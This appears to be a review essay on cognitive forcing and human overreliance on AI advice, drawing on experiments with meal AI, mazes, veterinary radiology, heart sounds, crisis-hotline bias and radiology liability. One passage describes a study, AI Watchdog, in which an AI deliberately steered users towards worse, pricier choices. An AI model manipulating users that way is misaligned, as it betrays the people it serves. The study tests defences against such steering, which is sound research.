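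The usual explanation is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. People make most decisions with System 1, usually with good results, and much of an expert's skill is recognizing familiar patterns quickly. But fast thinking also leads people, including experts, to make predictable mistakes.

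Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow its advice accordingly. Adding an explanation can then increase overreliance, because just having one makes the AI seem competent. Designers who add an explanation to each piece of advice assume that people will examine it with System 2. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, better explanations won't help much until something makes people think about them.

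### Three ways to hold back the advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. They then picked a replacement low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so random guessing would get the ingredient right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1%.

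A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing the one with the second most. On a plate of rice, chicken and beans, for instance, it might miss the rice and recommend replacing the beans. Its list of recognized ingredients would then leave out the rice, so an attentive person could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

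The experiment compared two ordinary designs with three forcing designs:

- **Explanation:** the advice appeared at once, with the ingredients the AI had recognized and four possible replacements, each with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour.
- **Explanation with confidence:** the same, plus a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure.
- **On request:** the advice and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
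- **Judge first:** participants gave an answer, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message that the AI was processing the image appeared for 30 seconds before the advice and explanation.

Each kind of forcing had its own rationale. Unrequested advice that contradicts people's own ideas can provoke resistance, so the button let them choose whether to see it. Answering first may make people curious about why the AI disagrees. Waiting may lead them to form their own guess and then check it against the explanation.

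Some participants also worked without AI. Each person tried two set-ups, judging 12 meals with each after one practice meal. The AI was wrong on three of every 12. The researchers paid participants $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a $3 bonus for the top performer in each of three batches.

### More errors caught, some good advice lost

The table combines the two ordinary designs and the three forcing designs. The "AI wrong" figures for people without AI come from the same meals.

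| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Complete answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Complete answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs rarely found the right ingredient, while about half of the people without AI did. Cognitive forcing closed a little under half of this gap. People did better because they followed the AI's mistakes less often, since they chose a different wrong ingredient about as often with either kind of design (27% and 26%).

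Over all the meals, however, forcing made no significant difference. People with either kind of design did better than people without AI but worse than the AI alone.

The tie implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't give that accuracy, but it follows from the other figures:

accuracy when the AI is right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) / 0.75

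This gives 72% for the ordinary designs and 67% for the forcing designs, a loss of about 5 points. Under the break-even condition, a gain of 19 points when this AI was wrong could make up for a loss of up to 6.3 points when it was right, so forcing came out ahead by only one point. The 5-point loss is calculated from rounded averages, and the researchers did not test it. Rounding alone could change it by more than a point.

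The same figures suggest that forcing did make people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. With the ordinary designs, people followed about 72% of right advice and 64% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0.22. With forcing, they followed 67% and 48%, and d′ was 0.49. The threshold for following advice, c, also rose from −0.47 to −0.19, so people seem to have become warier of all advice as well.

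The wariness would do more harm with a better AI. If people's behaviour stayed the same, forcing would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time, and would lower it by nearly 4 points with an AI that was right 95% of the time. For complete answers, the same calculation gives a net loss even at 75%. Forcing raised accuracy by 6 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by almost 5 when the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the overall loss was more than twice the gain. Overall accuracy fell from 35% to 33%, but the difference was not significant.

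The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the two ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of forcing works best or whether showing confidence helped. Each design provided only about 130 decisions on wrong advice, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. The designs may also have worked for different reasons. For example, in the on-request design, people who never clicked the button couldn't follow wrong advice, however little they thought about the meal.

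*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) makes a different objection: forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision. In the rice example, someone who suspected a mistake would find figures on substitutes for beans but nothing to help them compare beans with rice.

### Did people dislike being slowed down?

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off, with people giving the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, offer limited support for this:

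| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The ordinary and forcing designs differed significantly only in complexity. People did not find the task harder with forcing, and they liked the forcing designs significantly better than working without AI.

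The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. Participants who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, did worse on the meals the AI got wrong. But people who trust an AI tend to follow it more, so they will make more mistakes when it is wrong whichever design they use. Participants who were keener to use the system also found the right ingredient less often when the AI was right. Following its advice too readily can't explain that. They may have been less careful, or worse at the task.

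According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, Buçinca said that participants disliked the forcing designs, a stronger reaction than these averages suggest. In the same article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may accept such obstacles, but that consumers will usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. The experiment couldn't test this prediction because its participants were paid to finish and had no easier system to switch to.

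### People who enjoy thinking

Cognitive forcing might mainly help people who already like to think hard. To test this, Buçinca and colleagues used four questions from a standard questionnaire to measure how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking (their "need for cognition"), then split the participants into two groups at the median score.

| | High need: ordinary | High need: forcing | Low need: ordinary | Low need: forcing |
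|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Complete answer right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition and could widen the gap between them and others. The clearest evidence is that when the AI was wrong, the accuracy of complete answers rose by 9 points in the high group and by 3 points (not significant) in the low group. But the gains in choosing the ingredient were 21 and 17 points, both significant. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant gain in only one group does not show that the two gains differ. Neither group's accuracy over all meals changed significantly.

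People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy hard thinking, had better results overall but followed the AI's mistakes more often than the others did, with both kinds of design. People with a low need for cognition more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI had not suggested.

People with a high need for cognition, who supposedly gained most from forcing, rated it significantly lower than the ordinary designs. Their average trust was 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 with the ordinary designs, and their willingness to use the system was 3.44 and 3.75. Ratings from people with a low need for cognition did not differ significantly between the designs. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest trying stricter forcing on this second group, who might benefit from it and accept it.

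### Weighing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a choice, even if people aren't fully aware of making it, rather than an inevitable result of fast thinking. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of being right, and accept the advice when checking isn't worth the effort.

This could explain why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. Checking an AI's reasons for its answer to a reading-comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question without help. An explanation should help when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task.

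Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was generally right 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy of 83.5% in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. When the AI explained its answer, it usually highlighted a path to the exit it recommended. If the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

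| Study | What changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced it in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 (340 people) | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | Lower with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| 3 (286 people) | How obvious the explanation made the AI's mistake | None when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
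| 4 (114 people) | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | Lower with the larger bonus |

The first three studies share many participants. In the study of obvious mistakes, only 15 people saw the path that turned blue, so the finding of no overreliance is less certain than it sounds. A fifth study, with 76 people, measured how much money explanations were worth to participants. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

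In the large mazes, the highlighted path also raised accuracy across all cases, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. It therefore did more than make people warier, probably because a path that goes through a wall proves there is a mistake. Few real explanations are that conclusive. A list of the symptoms behind a diagnosis, for example, doesn't show whether the diagnosis is wrong.

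Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as another way of changing the time and effort people must spend. A 30-second wait makes copying the AI's answer slower, and someone who has already judged the meal needs little extra effort to check the advice. These experiments can't easily separate the two theories, because a larger bonus might work by making people switch to slow thinking. But the theories have different implications for design. An interruption should help if people accept bad advice because nothing interrupts them. If they accept it because checking takes too much effort, an interruption that leaves checking just as difficult may achieve little, and designers should make mistakes easier to see.

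The cost-benefit account also makes it unclear how far the meal experiment's results apply elsewhere. Participants had little to gain from checking the AI's advice, since only the top performer in each batch earned a bonus. Professionals with more at stake might check more without cognitive forcing, though they may also have less time.

Need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, made no clear difference to how explanations affected people in the large mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to. An unplanned analysis did find a difference in the medium mazes. The researchers suggest that the large mazes were so demanding that even people who enjoy thinking tended to rely on the AI.

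### Leaving part of the explanation out

Another kind of cognitive forcing shows people only part of the AI's explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. Sander de Jong, Ville Paananen and colleagues tested such partial explanations in 2025. Summarizing the study in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong reports that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. Need for cognition had effects similar to those in the meal experiment.

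This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking. In the large mazes, a complete path made an otherwise exhausting check easy. A partial explanation of a hard problem leaves people with the work they hoped to avoid. This kind of forcing may therefore fail when people most need help spotting a mistake.

Two later papers describe the evidence on partial explanations differently. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) list them among the approaches that reduce overreliance, while *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that they reduce it less than full explanations do. Both could be true if partial explanations are better than none, but showing the full explanation would then be better still.

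De Jong also warns that nearly all the evidence on cognitive forcing comes from single sessions. People who meet the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking, as they learn to dismiss repeated security warnings. Employers that measure speed may not tolerate the delay forcing adds, especially if a competing product gives the same advice without it.

### Questions about an AI's plan

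AI systems now often write a plan before starting a longer task, and users are supposed to check it. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether cognitive forcing helps users check these plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw a plan and a finished draft from GPT-4o, now an old model. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

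Before giving feedback on the AI's work, one group answered questions about what the AI had assumed in one or more steps. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The researchers then checked whether each person had correctly identified the error, or the lack of one, in their feedback.

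The group that answered questions about assumptions had the lowest overreliance and the highest accuracy, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But that group did significantly better only than the group that answered the "what if" questions, not than the control group. The experiment therefore suggests that questions about assumptions work better than "what if" questions, but not that either kind works better than asking no questions.

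A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict even this:

| Group | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% |
| Both kinds of question | 2 | 42% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% |
| "What if" | 4 | 58% |

The order is exactly reversed. The results for the tasks are reversed too, since accuracy on plans that contained errors was higher in the adjusted analysis but lower in the unadjusted one. One possible reason is that the analysis accidentally counted wrong judgments as right, in which case the 33% would be an error rate and the two analyses would agree. If the labels are correct, the questions about assumptions may have made people less accurate than no questions. Even then, the comparison with the control group is unclear, because one test found a significant difference and another did not.

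Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the questions did not make the work feel noticeably harder. People who answered both kinds of question rated the questions more helpful than people who answered only one kind, but they were not significantly better at judging the AI's work. As with hedged chatbot answers, the version people like best may not be the one that helps them most.

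Requiring more effort didn't help in *AI Watchdog* either. 150 people chatted with an AI that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. Without a warning, people followed 72% of the steered recommendations. A warning during the chat that they could dismiss reduced this to 54%. When they had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. The experiment didn't measure how people treated sound advice, so even the dismissible warning may have made them warier of everything the AI recommended.

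### How much a pause can fix

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, raised some doubts about forcing in an April 2022 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Hullman argues that if an interruption is enough to improve people's decisions, they weren't thinking carefully in the first place, and the result does little to explain why they misjudge information when they do pay attention. The harder cases are people who think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions. Hullman accepts that a pause may still improve decisions more than many cleverer tools do.

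In a comment under the post, Hullman suggests using forcing as a baseline. Making people stop and think shows how much they gain just from paying attention, and researchers who propose a new explanation or confidence display could then check whether it adds to that gain. The meal experiment only partly provides this baseline because all three forcing designs also included an explanation, so the results don't show what forcing would achieve with advice alone.

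On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working without the AI chose the wrong ingredient 51% of the time. A pause could not teach people which foods contain the most carbohydrate, so even one that removed all the influence of the AI's bad advice would only have returned their error rate to 51%.

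## Judging before seeing the AI's answer in medical decisions

Having people judge first is probably the easiest of the meal experiment's forcing designs to use in a hospital. Doctors already record what they find, so the software only has to hide its answer until they have done so. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing made laypeople copy fewer of an AI's mistakes, but doctors may respond differently because they have training and settled habits.

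### Two possible anchors

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information about a question. *Suicide Risk Assessments*, which credits the idea to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, cites a review that found a strong link between anchoring and inaccurate diagnosis. A doctor who sees an AI's answer first may adjust it too little and look mainly for evidence that supports it.

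The order in which a radiologist forms her own estimate and sees the AI's can change her decision. In a hypothetical case, she would estimate a 20% chance of a fracture on her own, while the AI estimates 80%. If she sees the AI's figure first and moves a third of the way towards her own view, she ends at 60% and reports a fracture. If she writes down 20% first and moves a third of the way towards the AI's figure, she ends at 40% and reports none.

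Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer could protect a clinician from the AI's errors in two ways. She has to examine the whole image before the answer can direct her attention, and she then has her own judgment to compare with it. If the two disagree, she knows that at least one is wrong and that the case needs another look.

But her own 20% is an anchor too. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) write in *Who Goes First?* that people find it hard to reverse a decision because they don't want to waste the effort they put into it, dislike contradicting themselves, and look for evidence that they were right. They also cite a study in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversals improved the results.

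Professionals also tend to favor their own view. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgment. Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays also gave their own reading too much weight. Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice might therefore help doctors recognize wrong advice, or it might just make them keep their first answer whether or not the advice is right.

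### Veterinary radiologists and X-rays of dogs

Fogliato and colleagues tested two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image (AI-first). The other eight recorded their diagnoses, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their diagnoses (human-first).

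The researchers counted a finding as present in an image if at least half of the 10 to 13 expert radiologists who had diagnosed that image earlier had reported it. They deliberately favoured images on which these experts disagreed.

The AI was right on 94% of the findings, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 93%, because only 7% of the findings were present. When the AI flagged a finding, it was right just 52% of the time, so flagged findings were worth checking carefully before reporting them.

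| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding when the AI did not flag it | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

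The "clearer" findings are those where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, so their right answers are the most reliable. On these findings, human-first readers agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They gained 4 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. By the break-even condition, this combination raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time, and this AI was right far more often.

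The same figures give a d′ of 2.06 for AI-first readers and 1.97 for human-first readers, so judging first did not make readers better at telling right advice from wrong. The threshold for following advice, c, was higher for human-first readers (−0.57) than for AI-first readers (−0.72). The groups were small and the differences could be partly chance, but they look like the effect of readers being warier of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong.

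The flags influenced the AI-first readers. Findings with 58% and 62% confidence hardly differ, but only the second gets a flag. AI-first readers reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, an increase of 28 points. Human-first readers reported 25% and 40%, an increase of 15 points. Human-first readers hardly ever changed a diagnosis after seeing the flags, so much of their increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The flags' effect on AI-first readers is therefore probably closer to 13 points, the difference between the two increases, than to the full 28.

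Human-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. In 65 of these they switched to the AI's answer, about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with it. They switched far less often when they disagreed with the AI than the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets did, and in practice they worked almost as if they had no AI.

An unplanned analysis suggests that anchoring depended on how serious the finding was. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first reported it 67% of the time, and those who made their own judgment first reported it 65% of the time. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists examined the dangerous findings carefully in either order but relied more on the AI for minor ones when they saw its answer first.

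### Time, second opinions and acceptance

Judging first did not measurably slow the work. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual readers' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a moderate delay. Human-first readers often spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it. Even so, they were less inclined to think the AI made them faster, rating its effect on speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group.

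Judging first also made radiologists less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged. They wanted one 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who saw the AI's output first. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists who saw the AI's output first considered it more seriously, since they treated a disagreement as a reason for another check.

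AI-first readers were also less likely to want a second opinion when they and the AI reported the same finding (1%, compared with 3%). This result is less welcome, because almost half the AI's flags were wrong, so its agreement should have reassured them very little. Readers who saw the flag first also can't be sure they reached the same finding independently. However, some participants never asked for a second opinion, so these averages depend on the habits of a few people.

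Fogliato and colleagues suggest still showing the AI's answer first, but asking radiologists to write down their reasons whenever they reject confident advice about a critical finding. This would probably be more popular than making everyone judge first. But it adds work only for radiologists who disagree with the AI, which gives them a reason to agree with it even when it is wrong.

The experiment has other limits besides its size. The radiologists had one image per dog and no clinical history, and they knew that their answers would not affect any dog's treatment. The researchers also set the threshold for statistical significance at 10% instead of the usual 5%, and the difference in how often radiologists reported flagged findings would not have been significant at 5%.

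A trial with doctors suggests the same. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used AI as a first opinion averaged 85% on diagnostic cases, those who used it as a second opinion averaged 82%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 75%. The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors could lose a lot of accuracy by resisting its advice. The two groups with AI did not differ significantly overall, but the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient.

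### An AI that gradually fails

Judging first should be most useful when the AI is often wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI that got steadily worse. The 48 participants listened to recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. They are described as physicians in the paper, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were doctors still in supervised training and 11 were experienced doctors.

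Participants read at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. Half the participants saw its answer just before each recording. The others first classified the recording and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and could listen again before giving a final classification.

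Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Over the whole experiment, the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, where participants could have scored 100% by rejecting every AI answer, the human-first group was right 52% of the time and the AI-first group 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the human-first group would do better.

The human-first group's initial answers show how well participants did without help. The accuracy of these answers did not fall significantly from block to block. From the second block on, however, the group's final answers were less accurate than its initial ones, because some participants gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's advice.

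Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful human oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard when the AI worked well, scoring 81% in the first block while the AI scored 90%. When the AI worked badly, they missed the second standard by doing worse than people working alone.

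### Doubting themselves before doubting the AI

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 42% of the AI-first group and 33% of the human-first group said they had noticed the decline.

Recording a first judgment should have made the decline easier to spot, because anyone who judges first can see how often the AI disagrees with them. The table shows how many disagreements to expect in ten recordings for a hypothetical doctor who is right 75% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

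| | AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten |
|---|---|---|
| As described to participants | 96% | 2.7 |
| First block | 90% | 3 |
| Second block | 60% | 4.5 |
| Third block | 50% | 5 |
| Last block | 0% | 7.5 |

A rise from three disagreements to four or five would be hard to notice. A rise to seven or eight strongly suggests that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether the AI or the doctor has got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants blamed themselves. In the human-first group, participants' confidence in their initial answers had fallen by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the last block.

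At first, the invented doctor would have good reason to doubt their own judgment, because if the AI is right 96% of the time, it is right in about 89% of their disagreements. Participants who believed the advertised figure were therefore sensible to defer to the AI, and judging first could not protect them once that figure was no longer true. Judging first might have worked better if the researchers had given them a lower figure, or none.

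The evidence for this account is still limited, and Schlicker and colleagues call it tentative. By the end of the experiment, confidence in final answers had fallen from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust had fallen by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. The claim that people doubted themselves first depends on when each decline became statistically significant.

The human-first group's poor result in the last block also calls for caution, because it comes from only ten recordings per person and scores varied widely. In a simple test based on the published averages and spreads, the 12-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers did establish that the difference between the groups changed over the four blocks. Since the groups did about equally well overall, the human-first group was probably slightly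 ahead before the last block.

In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down. They therefore can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's wrong answers. Unaided accuracy held up, so the mismatch doesn't seem to have made the sounds much harder to judge, but it may have changed how people treated the advice. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could also have affected the results. A real system would probably fail less suddenly than the one in the study.

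In Fogliato's study, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were barely influenced by it, while those in Schlicker's gave up correct answers to agree with the AI. Differences between the participants may explain this. Fogliato's were veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience, doing their usual work with an AI that often raised false alarms. Almost half of Schlicker's participants had no professional experience, and only 11% specialized in cardiology. If these differences are the reason, recording a judgment first protects people only as far as they trust that judgment, and experts may hold on to their first answers too firmly while beginners may give theirs up too easily.

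### Biased advice about mental health emergencies

An AI can also make systematic errors, such as treating people differently because of their race or religion. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Participants read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The biased version of the AI recommended the police much more often when the summary described the man as African-American or Muslim.

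In a 2026 study in Scientific Reports, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing designs on similar decisions, with 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, the designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. That group may also have gained less from forcing in the meal experiment.

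One possible reason for the failure is that forcing makes people think about a single case. Advice to call the police about an agitated man may look reasonable whoever he is. The bias shows only when someone compares the advice for similar men of different backgrounds, and a person who thinks harder about one call still has nothing to compare it with. Someone who audits hundreds of recommendations is much better placed to find the bias.

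### A checklist for doctors working without AI

Cognitive forcing began in medicine. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist called SLOW in a randomized trial. The trial used ten written cases, each designed to trigger a common bias, such as fixing on an earlier diagnosis. After each case, doctors using the checklist had to consider whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst case was.

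Doctors who used the checklist got 2.8 of the ten cases right on average, and those without it got 3.1. The checklist group took about 25 minutes in total, and the control group took about 23. Neither difference was significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some participants just clicked through the checklist.

About three quarters of the trial's 300 volunteers dropped out, most after one or two cases. That left about 75 people, less than half the number the researchers had planned for. They had hoped for an improvement of ten percentage points, or one more case in ten. Even with so few people, the results make a gain that large unlikely, since the plausible effects range from almost one case fewer in ten to about half a case more. But the people who stayed may differ from those who left, and the result applies to one checklist on one occasion.

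In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud while they worked through the cases, most of them with the checklist. They liked the checklist, and the researchers judged that it made the participants' plans for patients safer. But participants rarely changed their minds once they had answered, and did so only slightly more often with the checklist than without it. The veterinary radiologists were also reluctant to change their answers, so asking people to reconsider may not help much once they have committed to an answer.

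Some researchers argue that lack of knowledge causes more diagnostic errors than biased thinking does. O'Sullivan and Schofield reply that their cases needed no advanced knowledge, yet experienced doctors made the same mistakes as students. Even if biased thinking was the cause, their checklist did not correct it.

### Keeping skills and keeping a record

Judging first may be worth the trouble even if it doesn't make today's diagnoses more accurate. Schlicker and colleagues point out that doctors who leave a task to AI may lose the skill to do it, and that requiring an independent judgment may help them keep it. This is plausible, and *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered an AI's recommendations instead of just accepting them. But neither Schlicker nor Fogliato followed participants over time, so their studies can't show whether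 judging first helps doctors keep their skills over the years.

A more certain benefit of having doctors enter a judgment before they see the AI's answer is the record it leaves. A hospital can use that record to measure how accurate doctors are without help, how often they change their judgment, and, once the true diagnoses are known, whether they change it in the right cases. The hospital can't measure these things if the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

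Software could also count how often doctors' first judgments disagree with the AI's answers. In the example of the doctor who is right 75% of the time, a rise from three disagreements in ten cases to five is too small for one person to notice, but it would be obvious across hundreds of cases. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems for such changes, because doctors treating patients under time pressure would struggle to do so. First judgments would give hospitals and developers useful data for this, whether or not making them helps the doctors.

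### How jurors assign blame

A record of the first judgment may also matter in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026), the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented case. An AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that is dangerous for someone with a bleed, suffered permanent brain damage and sued.

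Of the participants who read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% sided with the patient. The share was 53% among those who read that the radiologist had examined it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

The two versions differ in the number of readings as well as the order, so jurors may have been rewarding the extra reading and not the independent judgment. AuntMinnie's report on the study, *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. This doesn't fit the case, because the radiologist had overruled the AI.

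In both versions, the radiologist rejected correct advice and the patient suffered the same harm, so the second reading reduced the blame without making the patient safer. In Fogliato's experiment, readers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to follow correct advice. Working in that order might also protect them from the consequences of rejecting it. A hospital that adopted this order for legal reasons could end up with more of these mistakes.

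But the fear of blame also distorts decisions. Radiology researcher Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with an AI, because wrongly disagreeing will count against them. When they accept its false alarms, patients face unnecessary scans and worry. Radiologists might reject more of these false alarms if a recorded first judgment made it safer to disagree, but the juror study did not test this because it did not measure how radiologists behave.

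Bernstein and colleagues also presume that reading twice makes diagnoses more accurate by preventing anchoring, but the experiments with radiologists and heart sounds give little support for that. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says the question needs more research, ideally with radiologists who read the same cases under different procedures. He also accepts that reading twice takes longer, and leaves each practice to weigh the time against the legal protection.

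Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes also reduces blame, and it takes none of the radiologist's time. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same team, in which half the participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed. When participants also learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share fell to a third.

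## Delaying the advice and deciding which cases deserve the time

Instead of asking people for a first judgment, a designer can add a delay, which can mean three things. The AI's advice may arrive late, as in the meal experiment with its 30-second wait, so people can look at the case before seeing any advice. They may see the advice at once but have to wait before answering. Or they may get extra time only on certain cases, usually those where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

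### When the AI's answer arrives late

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a slower response may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps someone decide about parole, even though a word processor should respond quickly. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes online and in-person experiments in which people made simple visual judgments with an algorithm's advice, which different groups received at different speeds. When the advice came slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

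Most tools for reducing overreliance also make people reject some right advice, but here people accepted more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. However, the experiments compared good algorithms with bad ones. A hospital usually has one algorithm that is mostly right, so its doctors need the different skill of spotting its occasional mistakes.

A longer wait can also make people think less of an algorithm's prediction, as Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. People take a slow human forecast as a sign of effort and quality because they think prediction is hard for humans, but they think it is easy for algorithms and so give them no credit for effort. Perhaps a wait helps only when people have something to examine in the meantime, as Park's participants did.

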